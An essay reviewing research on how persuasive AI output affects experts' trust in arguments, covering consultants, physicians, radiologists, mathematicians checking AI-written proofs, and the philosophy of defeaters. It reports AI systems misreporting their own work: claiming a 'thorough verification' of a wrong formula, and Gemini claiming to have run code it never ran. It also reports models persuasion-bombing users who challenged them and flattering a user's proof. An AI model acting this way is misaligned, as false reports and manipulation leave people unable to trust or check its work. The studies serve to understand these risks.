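In a study that comes closer to persuasion, management consultants could question GPT-4, which the dermatology physicians couldn't do with CORA. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026), a *Harvard Business Review* article, reports that 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group used the model for business analysis. When they challenged its conclusions, it often argued harder instead of reconsidering, with appeals to its credibility, to logic and to emotion. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model flooded users with data and analyses they hadn't asked for, which could lead them to override their own expert judgment.

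Many companies expect to catch AI errors by having a person check the output before anyone acts on it. Hila Lifshitz, a co-author of the study, told MIT Sloan that this arrangement "is compromised" because checking the model's work triggers the persuasion. If she is right, an expert's questions can make a false claim harder to reject, at least when the answers come only from the AI that made the claim.

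The education technologist Stephen Downes is less impressed by the study. He notes that it used the 2023 version of GPT-4, and he doubts that the consultants' task had a correct answer. He says a model asked to validate its answer is imitating what people do in that position, as when a business student defends an analysis against a professor's objections. If the task had no correct answer, nobody can say how often the model talked consultants out of a correct view, so the study can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio. It is better evidence of how GPT-4 responded to challenges than of how easily consultants give in.

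When newer models leave out a warning about causation, a follow-up message can bring it back. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, six scenarios in which two things were correlated but the data couldn't show that one caused the other, for example because there was no control group. When he framed the request as academic scrutiny, the models withheld a causal judgment and explained why in 92–100% of their responses. When he framed it as a request for practical advice, they did so in only 7–18%. Asking them to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships brought the warning back in 71–100% of cases.

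Okumura tested only models, so his results don't show how managers would have reacted. But in his follow-up message, he named the exact weakness in the argument. A consultant can get the model to confirm that a correlation is misleading if she already suspects it. Otherwise, she will probably receive a confident recommendation with no warning. Expertise would help her mainly in knowing what to ask.

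### Confidence without accuracy

People can also become more confident in an AI's answers without getting better at judging them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 laypeople a language model's answers to exam and trivia questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. One experiment varied the length of the explanations. The long ones ran to roughly 60 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest gave only the answer and the model's level of confidence.

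Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The measure was the probability that a randomly chosen right answer would receive a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, which is no clear difference. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' ordinary explanations included little of it.

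People responded to words such as "I am not sure". Their calibration and discrimination were both better in the cases where the model's wording matched its own probabilities. The models were older, and most of the participants didn't know the subjects. The result may not apply to experts, because a specialist might find a decisive mistake in a long explanation that would only impress a layperson.

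Two smaller findings also suggest that AI assistance can leave people overconfident. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims with AI-written explanations or retrieved passages averaged over 60% confidence even when they were wrong. Retrieved passages made them more confident than explanations did, whether they were right or wrong. Similarly, the dermatology physicians were swayed most by passages that seemed to support CORA's answer.

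AI users also overrate their own performance. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had 246 people answer 20 logical-reasoning questions from the American law school admission test with help from ChatGPT-4o. On average they got about 13 right, three more than a comparison group without AI, but they overestimated their score by four. People with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. The researchers found the same pattern in a second study of 452 people, this time paying them for accurate self-assessments.

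These participants were laypeople, although the questions came from law school material. If experts are similar, they will judge their own performance least reliably when AI is helping them most. Overconfidence can also persist after the help ends. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites research in which students practised with unrestricted access to a language model, did worse in a later exam without it, and didn't recognise the decline.

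The evidence is mixed. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which AI tools made people less overconfident in general but sometimes less precise in judging how well they had done. This may mean that their calibration improved while their discrimination got worse, which would be a poor trade for an expert.

### Whether expertise protects

A study of mammogram reading gives the clearest comparison of professionals with different levels of experience. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the researchers had written but attributed to a new AI product. They made the first ten suggestions correct, so that the radiologists would trust the product, and then made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

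| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, experience made hardly any difference to the radiologists' accuracy. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, though they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. They seem to have been better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, and this kind of protection preserves premise 1. If they had just ignored the AI, they would probably have been less accurate when it was right.

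The AI in this experiment gave short suggestions without arguments, and being wrong in 12 of 40 cases would soon give an attentive reader reason to doubt it. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also suggests that inexperience makes people more vulnerable, reporting that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with incorrect AI output more often than others do. It adds that people defer more when an AI's output is difficult to check, so specialists are probably most vulnerable to the claims that take longest to verify.

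The dermatology results don't settle whether experience helps physicians reject wrong advice. CORA improved accuracy at every level of experience, but a physician can become more accurate overall and still accept many wrong answers. Only 48 cases involved a physician who was right and received wrong advice, too few to compare by level of experience. Training in AI also doesn't appear to substitute for experience in medicine, since the physicians in Pakistan lost accuracy despite their 20-hour course. The trial didn't include untrained physicians, though, so the course may have prevented an even larger loss.

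Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, conjectures that sophisticated people may be more vulnerable to AI than others. He starts from the theory of epistemic vigilance, which holds that people check what others tell them for reasons to doubt it, such as hesitation or an obvious motive to lie. An AI gives few such reasons, because it writes just as fluently when it is wrong and has no visible stake in whether the user believes it.

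Maynard suggests several ways in which this could affect sophisticated users more:

- They use AI more, so it has more chances to influence them.
- They trust themselves to notice mistakes and may therefore check less.
- They may watch for the wrong problems. A programmer might catch an invented function name but not notice that the AI has changed how she thinks about the whole project.
- They are better at inventing reasons for what they already believe. Research by Kahan and colleagues found that people who were good with numbers were more politically polarised than others, because they used the skill to defend their own side.

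He calls the idea speculation that nobody has directly tested with AI, and he admits that heavy use might instead teach people when to distrust it. People with more technical knowledge of AI judged their own performance less accurately, which is consistent with his second point. But that finding comes from laypeople and doesn't show that an AI misled them more often.

The dermatology study fits his third point better. The physicians looked for evidence, as they were trained to, and rejected 92% of wrong answers that seemed to lack support. But a relevant passage from what read like a medical textbook was often enough to satisfy them. A persuader who knew what a profession accepts as good evidence could supply something that resembles it. Laypeople who had never learned to look for such evidence might be less impressed by it, though they would have fewer defences against other kinds of persuasion.

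The results for radiologists are evidence against a broad version of Maynard's conjecture, because the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best. But his conjecture is mainly about general sophistication, and he lists strong expertise in a narrow field among the things that may protect people. If the conjecture is right, experts may be most vulnerable just outside their own specialty.

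## How AI-written proofs affect mathematicians' trust in arguments

A mathematical proof should contain everything the reader needs, so an expert with enough time can check every step. A dermatologist, by contrast, can read all the available evidence and still be wrong because a decisive fact is missing. It should therefore be harder for AI to convince experts of false claims in mathematics than in almost any other field. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, describe a case where checking worked well. In 2011, Edward Nelson claimed that the standard axioms of arithmetic contradict each other, a view far from the mainstream. When someone pointed out a subtle flaw in his argument, he readily agreed and withdrew the claim.

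Klowden, who studies art, and Tao, a mathematician, say that mistakes are common in published proofs and that mathematicians often accept a plausible argument after very little checking.

### The smell of a proof

An experienced mathematician has an impression of whether a proof works long before she has checked its steps. Klowden and Tao say she is responding to the proof's "smell", a term they adapt from software engineering. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson listed ten signs that a claimed breakthrough is wrong, and a reader can notice such signs without finding a specific mistake.

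A proof seems right to mathematicians partly because it explains something. The reader can see which step matters most, which ideas are new and which parts are routine. Such a proof is also more likely to be repairable if it contains a mistake. One wrong sign can ruin a long calculation, but somebody can probably fix it if the strategy is clear and resembles others that have succeeded.

An expert's first impression of a proof was good evidence of whether it was correct, because human authors needed much the same understanding to write a convincing proof as to write a correct one. When they lacked it, the writing usually showed it. These impressions also helped outsiders get recognised. Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, says that mathematicians can recognise a brilliant proof by an unknown author at once, and cites Yitang Zhang's paper on the gaps between prime numbers.

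Even without AI, mathematicians were coming to rely too much on whether a proof seems right. In some fields, new papers routinely run to more than a hundred pages, and referees don't always check them line by line unless the result is very prominent.

AI weakens the cue because a language model can write what looks like a good proof without understanding the mathematics. It learns to write text that resembles correct human proofs, and training that rewards convincing text can increase the resemblance. Klowden and Tao say that an AI-written proof can appear flawless and still rest on a blunder such as the claim that all odd numbers are prime. Human mathematicians lose such misconceptions early in their training, so a referee has little reason to look for them in a polished paper. But she can't dismiss the paper outright, because the same model may solve a hard problem that experts get wrong.

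### Readers who have begun to discount AI-written papers

In a 2025 message that Kontorovich quotes, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard says he feels "far less motivated to read the paper properly" when AI wrote it, because language models will readily cover up gaps in an argument, or even lie, to reach the result. He says a human author believes that the proof is true, whereas a model is only trying to be plausible.

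This is an early sign of the discounting that premise 4 predicts, though Buzzard discounts the paper before it can convince him. Either way, he is less likely to learn from a correct proof.

Kontorovich argues that he would have to be suspicious even of a very reliable AI. He imagines one that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct. A reader who gave every paper a 99% chance of being correct would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell the flawed paper from the others. Mathematicians can judge a human-written paper by the quality of the writing or by how carefully the author treats awkward cases, but these cues would look the same in all 100 AI-written papers. Kontorovich would have to read them all to find the flawed one, and he might still miss it.

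For someone who wants to use a single theorem, 99% may be good enough. But mathematicians build on each other's theorems, so the risk accumulates. A result that relied on 69 of these papers would have only about an even chance of avoiding all the flawed ones.

Similarly, Boom (2026) says in *AI-generated conference submissions*, a discussion on a mailing list for type systems researchers, that he wouldn't trust a language model's proof unless a program such as Coq or Lean had checked it. The views of a few individuals don't show how most mathematicians now read proofs.

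Some mathematicians also reject AI-written proofs for reasons other than fear of being misled. Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, calls on mathematicians to stop using AI entirely and on departments to give AI-free papers more weight in promotions. One of his main objections is that people don't properly understand a proof unless they have written it themselves. This objection would apply even if every AI-written proof were correct, so a boycott based on it would be poor evidence for premise 4.

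### A missing factorial

*The AI Research Assistant* (Bui-Thanh, 2026) describes a plausible false step in unusual detail. Bui-Thanh, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, used Claude and ChatGPT to check his students' work on errors in numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve. When he asked one of them to verify a proof, it called the proof "rigorous and correct" and added "Nice work". The praise made him suspicious, so he asked it to check the algebra step by step, and that check saved him a lot of time.

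He then asked about a formula that the students had conjectured for integrating by parts any number of times. Integration by parts is a standard rule that turns an integral into terms evaluated at the ends of the interval plus a new integral. The AI tried the formula for three rounds of integration and found it failed. Bui-Thanh asked for a corrected version, and a couple of minutes later the AI said it had "completed a thorough verification" and presented a "fully correct" formula. This formula was also wrong, because it left out factorials (products such as 3! = 3 × 2 × 1) in the terms at the ends of the interval.

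A simple example shows how easily a reader could miss such an error. On the interval from 0 to 1, with the simplest choice of constants, integrating by parts twice gives:

∫₀¹ f(x) dx = f(1) − f′(1)/2! + (1/2!) ∫₀¹ x² f″(x) dx

If f(x) = x, the area is ½, and the formula correctly gives 1 − ½ + 0. Without the 2! under f′(1), it gives 1 − 1 = 0. But someone who tested the formula with only one round of integration would have missed the error, because the only factorial is then 1!, which equals 1.

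The AI had also just caught a real mistake in the students' formula, which made its own formula more believable. Bui-Thanh thinks its intermediate calculations may have been right. He found the error in the AI's formula by checking the algebra himself, and a second AI gave him the correct formula. He already knew what the last integral had to look like, so he was much better prepared than a reader who needed the AI for the whole derivation.

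A citation can also hide a false step. Shurui Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof about algebraic groups by Rethlas, an AI system Liu helped develop. Rethlas has to quote in full any outside theorem it uses, but the one it needed was in a copyrighted book. It instead cited a theorem in a survey by two of the book's authors. The proof of that theorem cited the book, but the theorem itself didn't state the fact Rethlas needed. A referee who looked up the citation would have found a real theorem on the right subject by the right people. Passages about the right disease similarly misled the physicians in the dermatology study.

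Liu calls this a small mistake, since the book did contain the missing fact. A bad citation doesn't make the conclusion false, but it means the reader hasn't yet seen a proof of it.

### Mistakes that AI reviewers missed

If AI writes proofs faster than people can read them, AI could also check them, but good writing can sway AI judges too. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven AI judges with 48 experts with PhD-level training, who spent over 1,000 hours grading AI-written proofs of 272 university-level problems. Several of the AI judges were too generous. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.5 overrated the proofs by up to 0.18 on average and Llama 4 Maverick by up to 0.36. The researchers say some judges rewarded persuasive language that had no sound logic behind it.

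Llama passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. Even if Llama passed every proof that the experts did, it would still have passed about 70% of those they failed. It was therefore at most 1.4 times as likely to pass a proof that the experts passed as one that they failed. The AI judges were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

Liu and his collaborators built a stricter checker called OSVerify. One AI divides a proof into parts and flags possible errors, and another decides whether each one is real. Liu's team compared OSVerify with simpler methods on three sets of proofs. The table shows the share of flawed proofs that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones.

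| Method | Putnam, an undergraduate competition | Hard2Verify, a set of difficult problems | First Proof, problems from current research |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI judge | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| A vote among 16 AI judgments | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained second AI | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

On the research problems, the ordinary version of OSVerify still passed 42% of the flawed proofs. It was about 2.3 times as likely to pass a correct proof as a flawed one, so its approval was useful evidence but far from conclusive. The developers used weak models for this test to imitate cases where a problem is too hard for the AI checking the proof.

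Liu also reports how OSVerify did with stronger models on new research. OpenAI had released eleven preprints by an internal model, each claiming progress on a central problem. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every one. OpenAI's review had missed these mistakes. Experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions survived revision. A mathematician who had accepted the flawed proofs would have ended up with true beliefs, as far as anyone knows. But the arguments she read didn't establish the conclusions, so she would have been relying on the model to reach true ones.

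In the second case, Liu and two co-authors used AI to draft a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found an error that affected three places in the draft and suggested fixes.

If the twelve rounds had been independent and each had just a 20% chance of catching the error, at least one would have caught it 93% of the time. Either each round had a much smaller chance than that or the models tended to miss the same things, so twelve approvals may be little better evidence than one that a proof is correct.

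Both accounts come from Liu, who helped develop OSVerify and co-wrote both the paper that introduced it and the Manin draft. He doesn't name the experts who confirmed OpenAI's mistakes or say how many false alarms the tool raised in these cases. The results fit the worry about AI review, but they are weaker evidence than an outside test would be.

There is also evidence, independent of OSVerify, that AI-written proofs contain errors. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, about half of them unverified. Liu cites a Retraction Watch report that within days OpenAI had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. These seventeen manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that figure includes only problems found in the first few days.

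None of these studies measured how often AI-written proofs convince mathematicians of false theorems. Gonzalez and colleagues used experts' grades as the correct answers, so their study couldn't have shown the experts being fooled.

### Proofs that a program can check

Boom and Kontorovich would both trust an AI-written proof if it had been checked by a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, one such program, an author states the theorem, then writes the proof line by line. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. If a step doesn't follow, Lean rejects it, however well the author can explain it.

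The reader therefore has to trust the kernel but doesn't need to find the argument convincing. Kontorovich, who sits on an advisory board for Lean, once had the AI AlphaProof fill in a step about the Riemann zeta function, which number theorists use to study primes. Even an expert could barely understand the resulting proof. Kontorovich already knew the step was true, and Lean had accepted the proof, so he moved on.

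Formal proofs could make mathematicians more willing to build on each other's work. As a graduate student, Kontorovich was allowed to cite only one theorem without understanding its proof, and he still feels responsible for understanding every result he uses. If Lean had certified those results, he could use them without understanding their proofs, much as an engineer uses standard parts.

The main obstacle to formalizing proofs has been the time it takes. In March 2026, Klowden and Tao estimated that turning an ordinary proof into a formal one takes five to ten times as long as writing the original. AI has since taken on much of this work. In August, OpenAI released Lean proofs for all ten of the results it had announced in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to Liu, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, with a short note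 and a Lean file of reportedly about 17 million lines. Nobody could read a file that long, so confidence in the proof has to come from the program that checks it.

### What a formal proof leaves to judgment

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not match what the mathematician meant. According to Fermat's last theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in natural numbers (starting at 1) if n is greater than 2. Klowden and Tao point out that an AI that allowed zero could produce a certified proof that the theorem is false. If zero is allowed, 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a solution.

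The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where the zeta function equals zero, carries a similar risk. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Lean gives it an arbitrary one there. If that value had been zero, an AI could have "disproved" the usual statement of the hypothesis with a proof too long for anyone to read. Kontorovich reports that David Loeffler and Michael Stoll worked out the value and found it isn't zero.

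Experts make such translation mistakes often. When Kontorovich wrote formal statements for AlphaProof to prove, it disproved "embarrassingly many" of them, usually because he had left out an assumption. OpenAI's September 2026 proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, came with about 230,000 lines of Lean, but critics questioned whether the formal statement matched the informal one.

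With formal verification, experts therefore have to judge only the statement and its definitions, which is a much smaller task than judging the whole proof. A persuasive AI could still talk them into accepting the wrong statement, but it would have far fewer places to hide a mistake.

Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether the result matters. Klowden and Tao worry about "odorless" proofs, which pass every formal test but teach the reader very little. In an informal proof that Liu describes, Rethlas found a counterexample to one conjecture in combinatorics, about structures called matroids, but didn't connect its method to a second one. The human authors generalised the method and refuted both conjectures.

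### Mathematicians who are less worried

Christian Szegedy, who leads the development of an AI that writes formal proofs, told Kontorovich that it doesn't matter if some formal statements are wrong. He said people will find the mistakes in useful statements when they try to use them, and nobody will build on useless ones.

Kontorovich supports his view with the example of a basic theorem, which says that for any positive number, however small, there is a natural number N such that 1/N is smaller. In Lean, 1/0 equals 0, so a version that carelessly allows N = 0 is trivially true. But anyone who tried to use that version to prove that the sequence 1, ½, ⅓, ... approaches zero would get stuck and discover the problem.

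This works because Lean stops people from using a theorem to prove more than follows from it. In an ordinary paper, nothing stops an author from building on a false result, so Szegedy's argument is much weaker for informal proofs. Kontorovich doesn't fully accept it even for formal ones, because an AI may not have run the checks it claims to have run. He recounts how mathematicians asked an experimental version of Gemini for the genus of a curve, a number that describes its shape. Gemini wrote correct code, claimed to have run it and answered 1, but the mathematicians knew that the genus was 2. A setting had blocked Gemini from using outside tools, so it had never run the code and had guessed the answer.

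Klowden and Tao find some reassurance in the history of computer-assisted proofs. The proofs of the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture were controversial at first because nobody could fully check them by hand. Mathematicians then developed new standards, such as publishing the code and separating the computer's calculations from the rest of the argument. But the programs only did calculations that people had designed, and mathematicians still wrote the argument. When AI writes the argument too, mathematicians will need standards for the prose as well as the code.

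### Why most fields have no equivalent

Lean can settle disputes because mathematicians agree on the axioms and on which steps are valid. A toxicologist's conclusion also depends on whether her samples were clean, whether rats react as people do and whether she left out an important study. A program could check her calculations but not these things. Even in mathematics, a proof assistant can't check much of the reasoning that guides research, such as an expert's sense of whether a method will work on other problems.

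Philosophers depend on arguments almost as much as mathematicians do, but they have no program that can check most of them. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) concedes that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. But readers have limited time and struggle to follow the details of arguments even slightly outside their specialty, so they need other evidence about what is worth reading. Who wrote an argument is one of the main things they can go by until weaker checks can do some of what Lean does for mathematics in fields like philosophy.

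## When it is rational to stop being moved by arguments

Premise 4 is that persuasive AI would give experts reason to discount their own sense of being convinced. This can be true only if it is sometimes right to ignore a convincing argument. Scott Alexander argued for this in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, years before chatbots could argue well.

Alexander had been convinced by Immanuel Velikovsky, a crank whose *Ages in Chaos* rewrites the history of the ancient world. Experts' rebuttals didn't resolve the question for him, because the replies to them seemed just as good. He stopped believing Velikovsky after reading other cranks. Several were almost as gifted and seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories contradicted each other. One explained Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, and another as a memory of a change in the Earth's orbit.

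He could therefore tell, without knowing any ancient history, that he was a poor judge of these arguments. If a reader finds each of five incompatible theories convincing, at least four of them are false. That gives him a rough idea of how easily false arguments in the field convince him, which is usually hard to find out.

Alexander now agrees that such arguments make sense but refuses to change his mind, which he calls the correct Bayesian response. He does this only with notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and otherwise trusts his own reasoning. But he thinks most people should be warier than he is, because politicians, dishonest businessmen and smooth-talking partners could argue them into anything. Most people protect themselves by rejecting any belief that sounds weird.

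Alexander thinks this habit helps protect society. He speculates that some clever engineers become terrorists because nobody has ever out-argued them, so they have never learned to distrust a good argument. Responsible doctors ignore exciting new studies until repeated trials and reviews support them. But he thinks the habit also has a drawback, because only people without it can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong, and make that idea familiar enough for others to consider it.

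Refusing to judge works for Alexander because he can accept what professors of archaeology think. The professors have no better-informed group to defer to. They could rely on excavations and inscriptions, but they would still need arguments to interpret that evidence. Similarly, doctors who wait for a review rely on reviewers who can tell good studies from bad ones. Refusing to judge may therefore be sensible for a layperson but a mistake for the experts he relies on.

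### A reason to distrust one's reasons

Philosophers would say Alexander had found an undercutting defeater, a reason to think your grounds for a belief don't support it. Suppose you look at a clock and conclude it is ten past three. If you then hear on the radio that it is four o'clock, you have a reason to think your belief is false. If your daughter instead tells you the clock stopped last night, you have an undercutting defeater. It may still be ten past three, but the clock no longer gives you any reason to think so.

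*Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR*, which describes a computer program that reasons with such defeaters, defines them more exactly. An undercutting defeater for an inference from P to Q is a reason to deny that P would be true only if Q were true. For example, a stopped clock would show ten past three whatever the time. Similarly, an AI that can convince an expert of anything would convince her of a claim whether or not it was true.

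Many defeaters only partly undermine a belief. If your daughter says that the clock sometimes runs twenty minutes slow, you should be less sure that it is exactly ten past three, but you can still rule out noon. Premise 4 depends on whether persuasive AI makes an expert's judgment uninformative, like a stopped clock, or only less reliable, like a slow one.

### Deller's argument

Ari Deller, a philosopher at Cambridge, thinks the damage would be severe and widespread. He wrote *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, which argues that such AI would undermine people's warrant (roughly, their justification) for beliefs they form through argument. McKenna (2026), in *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power*, a commentary on the paper, sets out its reasoning, which goes roughly as follows:

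1. Developers can train AI to persuade, because people can tell when something has persuaded them. Training it to be right is harder, because people often lack the knowledge or ability to check.
2. AI will therefore become very good at producing persuasive arguments for any conclusion, true or false.
3. A large share of the persuasive arguments in circulation will then be bad, because their conclusions are false or their reasons don't support them.
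4. An argument's being persuasive will no longer indicate that it is good.
5. People who form beliefs because of AI-written arguments will therefore have an undercutting defeater for those beliefs, which won't count as knowledge even when they are true.

Deller compares persuasive arguments to diamonds. Jewellers used to identify diamonds by how well they conducted heat. In the 1990s, manufacturers began to mass-produce moissanite, which passes the same test. The test became unreliable because there were now many such fakes on the market, not merely because a fake could pass it. Deller's point therefore differs from the traditional sceptic's point that any argument might be mistaken.

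The comparison also suggests that the fourth step is too strong. The heat test still rules out glass, so a stone that passes is more likely to be a diamond than an untested one. A jeweller should keep using the test, but trust it less and add another.

Even if the fifth step is correct, it may not justify ignoring arguments, because a claim can be worth acting on before anyone knows it is true. A physician who thinks a patient has a 60% chance of having meningitis starts treatment without knowing that the patient has it. Similarly, an argument that raises an expert's estimate of a hypothesis's probability from 20% to 33% doesn't give her knowledge, but it may give her a good reason to run an experiment.

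The first step is most plausible for the contested subjects Deller concentrates on, such as politics and ethics, because people can't easily check the answers. It is less plausible for chemistry or formal mathematics, where developers can reward a model for being right.

To the objection that people evolved to be wary of what others tell them, Deller replies that either AI's arguments will overcome this wariness, or people will become so wary that they reject good arguments too. These are the two harms to experts, misplaced confidence and refusal to update. But wariness can also be selective, which is the outcome experts should hope for and one that Deller leaves out. When dermatology physicians saw no support for an AI's answer, they switched to it about four times as often when it was right as when it was wrong.

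### Better arguments or more of them

McKenna agrees that we have a defeater for AI-written arguments, but he thinks it comes from their number. AI can produce arguments for every side of a question at almost no cost, and people with opposing commitments will use it to do so. Since the conclusions conflict, many of the arguments must be bad. Nobody will have time to examine more than a few, so the arguments only have to be about as persuasive as good human ones. This version of the argument therefore applies to existing models, not just superpersuasive ones.

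McKenna also asks why Deller's reasoning doesn't apply to intellectuals, who write persuasive arguments for incompatible conclusions all the time. If ten philosophers each publish a convincing defence of a different theory of consciousness, and no two of the theories can both be true, at least nine of the theories are wrong. McKenna thinks Deller's best answer is that good arguments take people a long time to write, so there are comparatively few of them. One could also accept the comparison and conclude that readers already had reason to be cautious about theories of consciousness.

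Being convinced by an argument becomes weaker evidence that its conclusion is true if the arguments AI adds are worse on average, or if an expert spends less time on each one. McKenna gives reasons to expect both, though how much worse the arguments would be depends on who uses the AI and for what. Having more arguments wouldn't weaken the evidence by itself. If AI multiplied the number of good and bad arguments alike by a hundred, an expert who read as many as before, just as carefully, would be no worse off.

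His earlier paper, *Sophistry on steroids*, focuses more on the risk that a few powerful actors will dominate the arguments people hear. An expert might find that harder to notice. Alexander could tell he was gullible because the cranks who convinced him contradicted each other. If a handful of companies supplied most arguments and their models all favoured the same mistaken conclusion, an expert would see no such contradictions.

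### Keeping a belief without an answer to the argument

Almost everyone ignores some arguments that they can't refute. Zeno argued that Achilles can never overtake a tortoise with a head start, because whenever he reaches the place where it was, it has moved on. Many people can't say exactly what is wrong with this argument, but they know it is wrong because they have seen fast runners overtake slow ones.

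The philosopher Jeremy Fantl's *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018) develops this into a general defence of closed-mindedness. Someone who knows that a conclusion is false knows that any argument for it is misleading, even if every step seems compelling, so they shouldn't be willing to let it reduce their confidence. Fantl thinks they sometimes shouldn't engage with the argument at all, because discussing it with a closed mind can be manipulative or ineffective. Alexander's polite nodding might be an example.

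Fantl thinks that a lack of expertise can help someone know that an argument is misleading. A layperson who can't find a flaw in an argument about quantum mechanics has little evidence that it is sound, because he would have missed a flaw anyway. A physicist's failure to find one is much better evidence, so she has less justification for dismissing the argument.

A persuasive enough AI would remove this disadvantage. If it could hide a flaw from a physicist as easily as from a layperson, the physicist would learn as little as the layperson does from failing to find one. She could then dismiss the argument, as the layperson does, and keep what she already knew.

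Ballantyne, in *Let Me Think About It More*, questions whether being an amateur makes it easier to keep one's knowledge while dismissing counterarguments. Fantl, in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, responds by clarifying why he thinks amateurs can have this advantage. One reason to doubt it is that amateurs usually have weaker grounds for their original beliefs. Someone who can't follow the arguments about a vaccine may not be able to know that it is unsafe.

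People who are wrong can also use Fantl's defence, since they too think they know. *Open mindedness as a corrective virtue* answers him by pointing to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Open-mindedness corrects for this bias, so someone who gives it up because he feels certain loses the correction when he may need it most.

Bayes' rule allows a middle course between accepting a convincing argument and ignoring it. Suppose a physicist gives a perpetual motion machine a 0.1% chance of working, and is four times as likely to encounter a convincing argument that it works if it does than if it doesn't. One such argument should raise her estimate only to 0.4%, so she can reasonably keep her belief without finding the flaw. Three independent ones should raise it to 6%. If she dismissed each argument completely because she "knew" the conclusion was false,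 she would miss the accumulating evidence.

Even if Fantl is right, his view mainly protects beliefs that experts already hold. Much of what an expert reads is about questions on which she has no firm view, such as whether a newly discovered protein causes a disease. She can't reject an argument about such a question on the grounds that she already knows its conclusion is false, so she has to decide how strongly her being convinced by it supports that conclusion.

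### When the expert knows who wrote the argument

If a chemist knows that an argument came from an AI that would have convinced her of the opposite just as easily, she should give no weight to how convincing she finds it. This doesn't give her a reason to distrust an argument that she knows a colleague worked out without AI.

She should also check this AI's record, because the label "written by AI" applies both to a reliable model and to one that a company has instructed to defend its product.

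She can still consider what the argument contains, since she can check some of it herself. She should treat the rest of its facts as she would a lawyer's, which may be accurate but are chosen to help one side.

### When the source is hidden

If the chemist can't tell which arguments came from the AI, she has to discount them all, but usually not completely. With the rates from the immunologist's example, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.1 only when she is about 86% sure that the AI wrote an argument, so suspicion alone doesn't justify ignoring it.

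She also learns from arguments that fail to convince her. In the same example, when an argument leaves her unconvinced, the probability that its claim is true falls from 20% to about 6%, with or without the AI. Since this AI almost always succeeds, an argument that fails probably came from a person, and she can judge people's arguments well. If she stopped paying attention to arguments, she would lose this evidence too.

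### When a trusted colleague repeats it

An argument may also reach her through someone she trusts. A colleague might read it in an AI's answer, find it convincing and explain it to her in his own words. She would not see any label on the original, and he may not remember where he got the idea.

The value of an expert's endorsement depends on how he checked the claim before endorsing it. Suppose an AI would persuade him of any claim, but he tests every claim in his laboratory and endorses only those that pass. If 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones pass, his endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 4. If he gets busy, tests only half the claims and endorses the rest untested, he will endorse about 90% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones, and the ratio drops to 1.5. If he stops testing, it drops to 1, although he is as honest and well trained as ever.

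She has probably trusted him for years because he formed his views from his own work, so she may not notice the change. She could make a worse mistake if three colleagues repeated the same argument. A claim she thought 1% likely should rise to about 39% if each of them had tested it independently, but stay at 1% if all three had simply believed the same AI. She therefore needs to ask them how they came to believe it and what they checked.

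### When complete refusal is right

An expert is right to be completely unmoved by a convincing argument only if the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. At any other ratio, the argument should change the expert's confidence, if only slightly.

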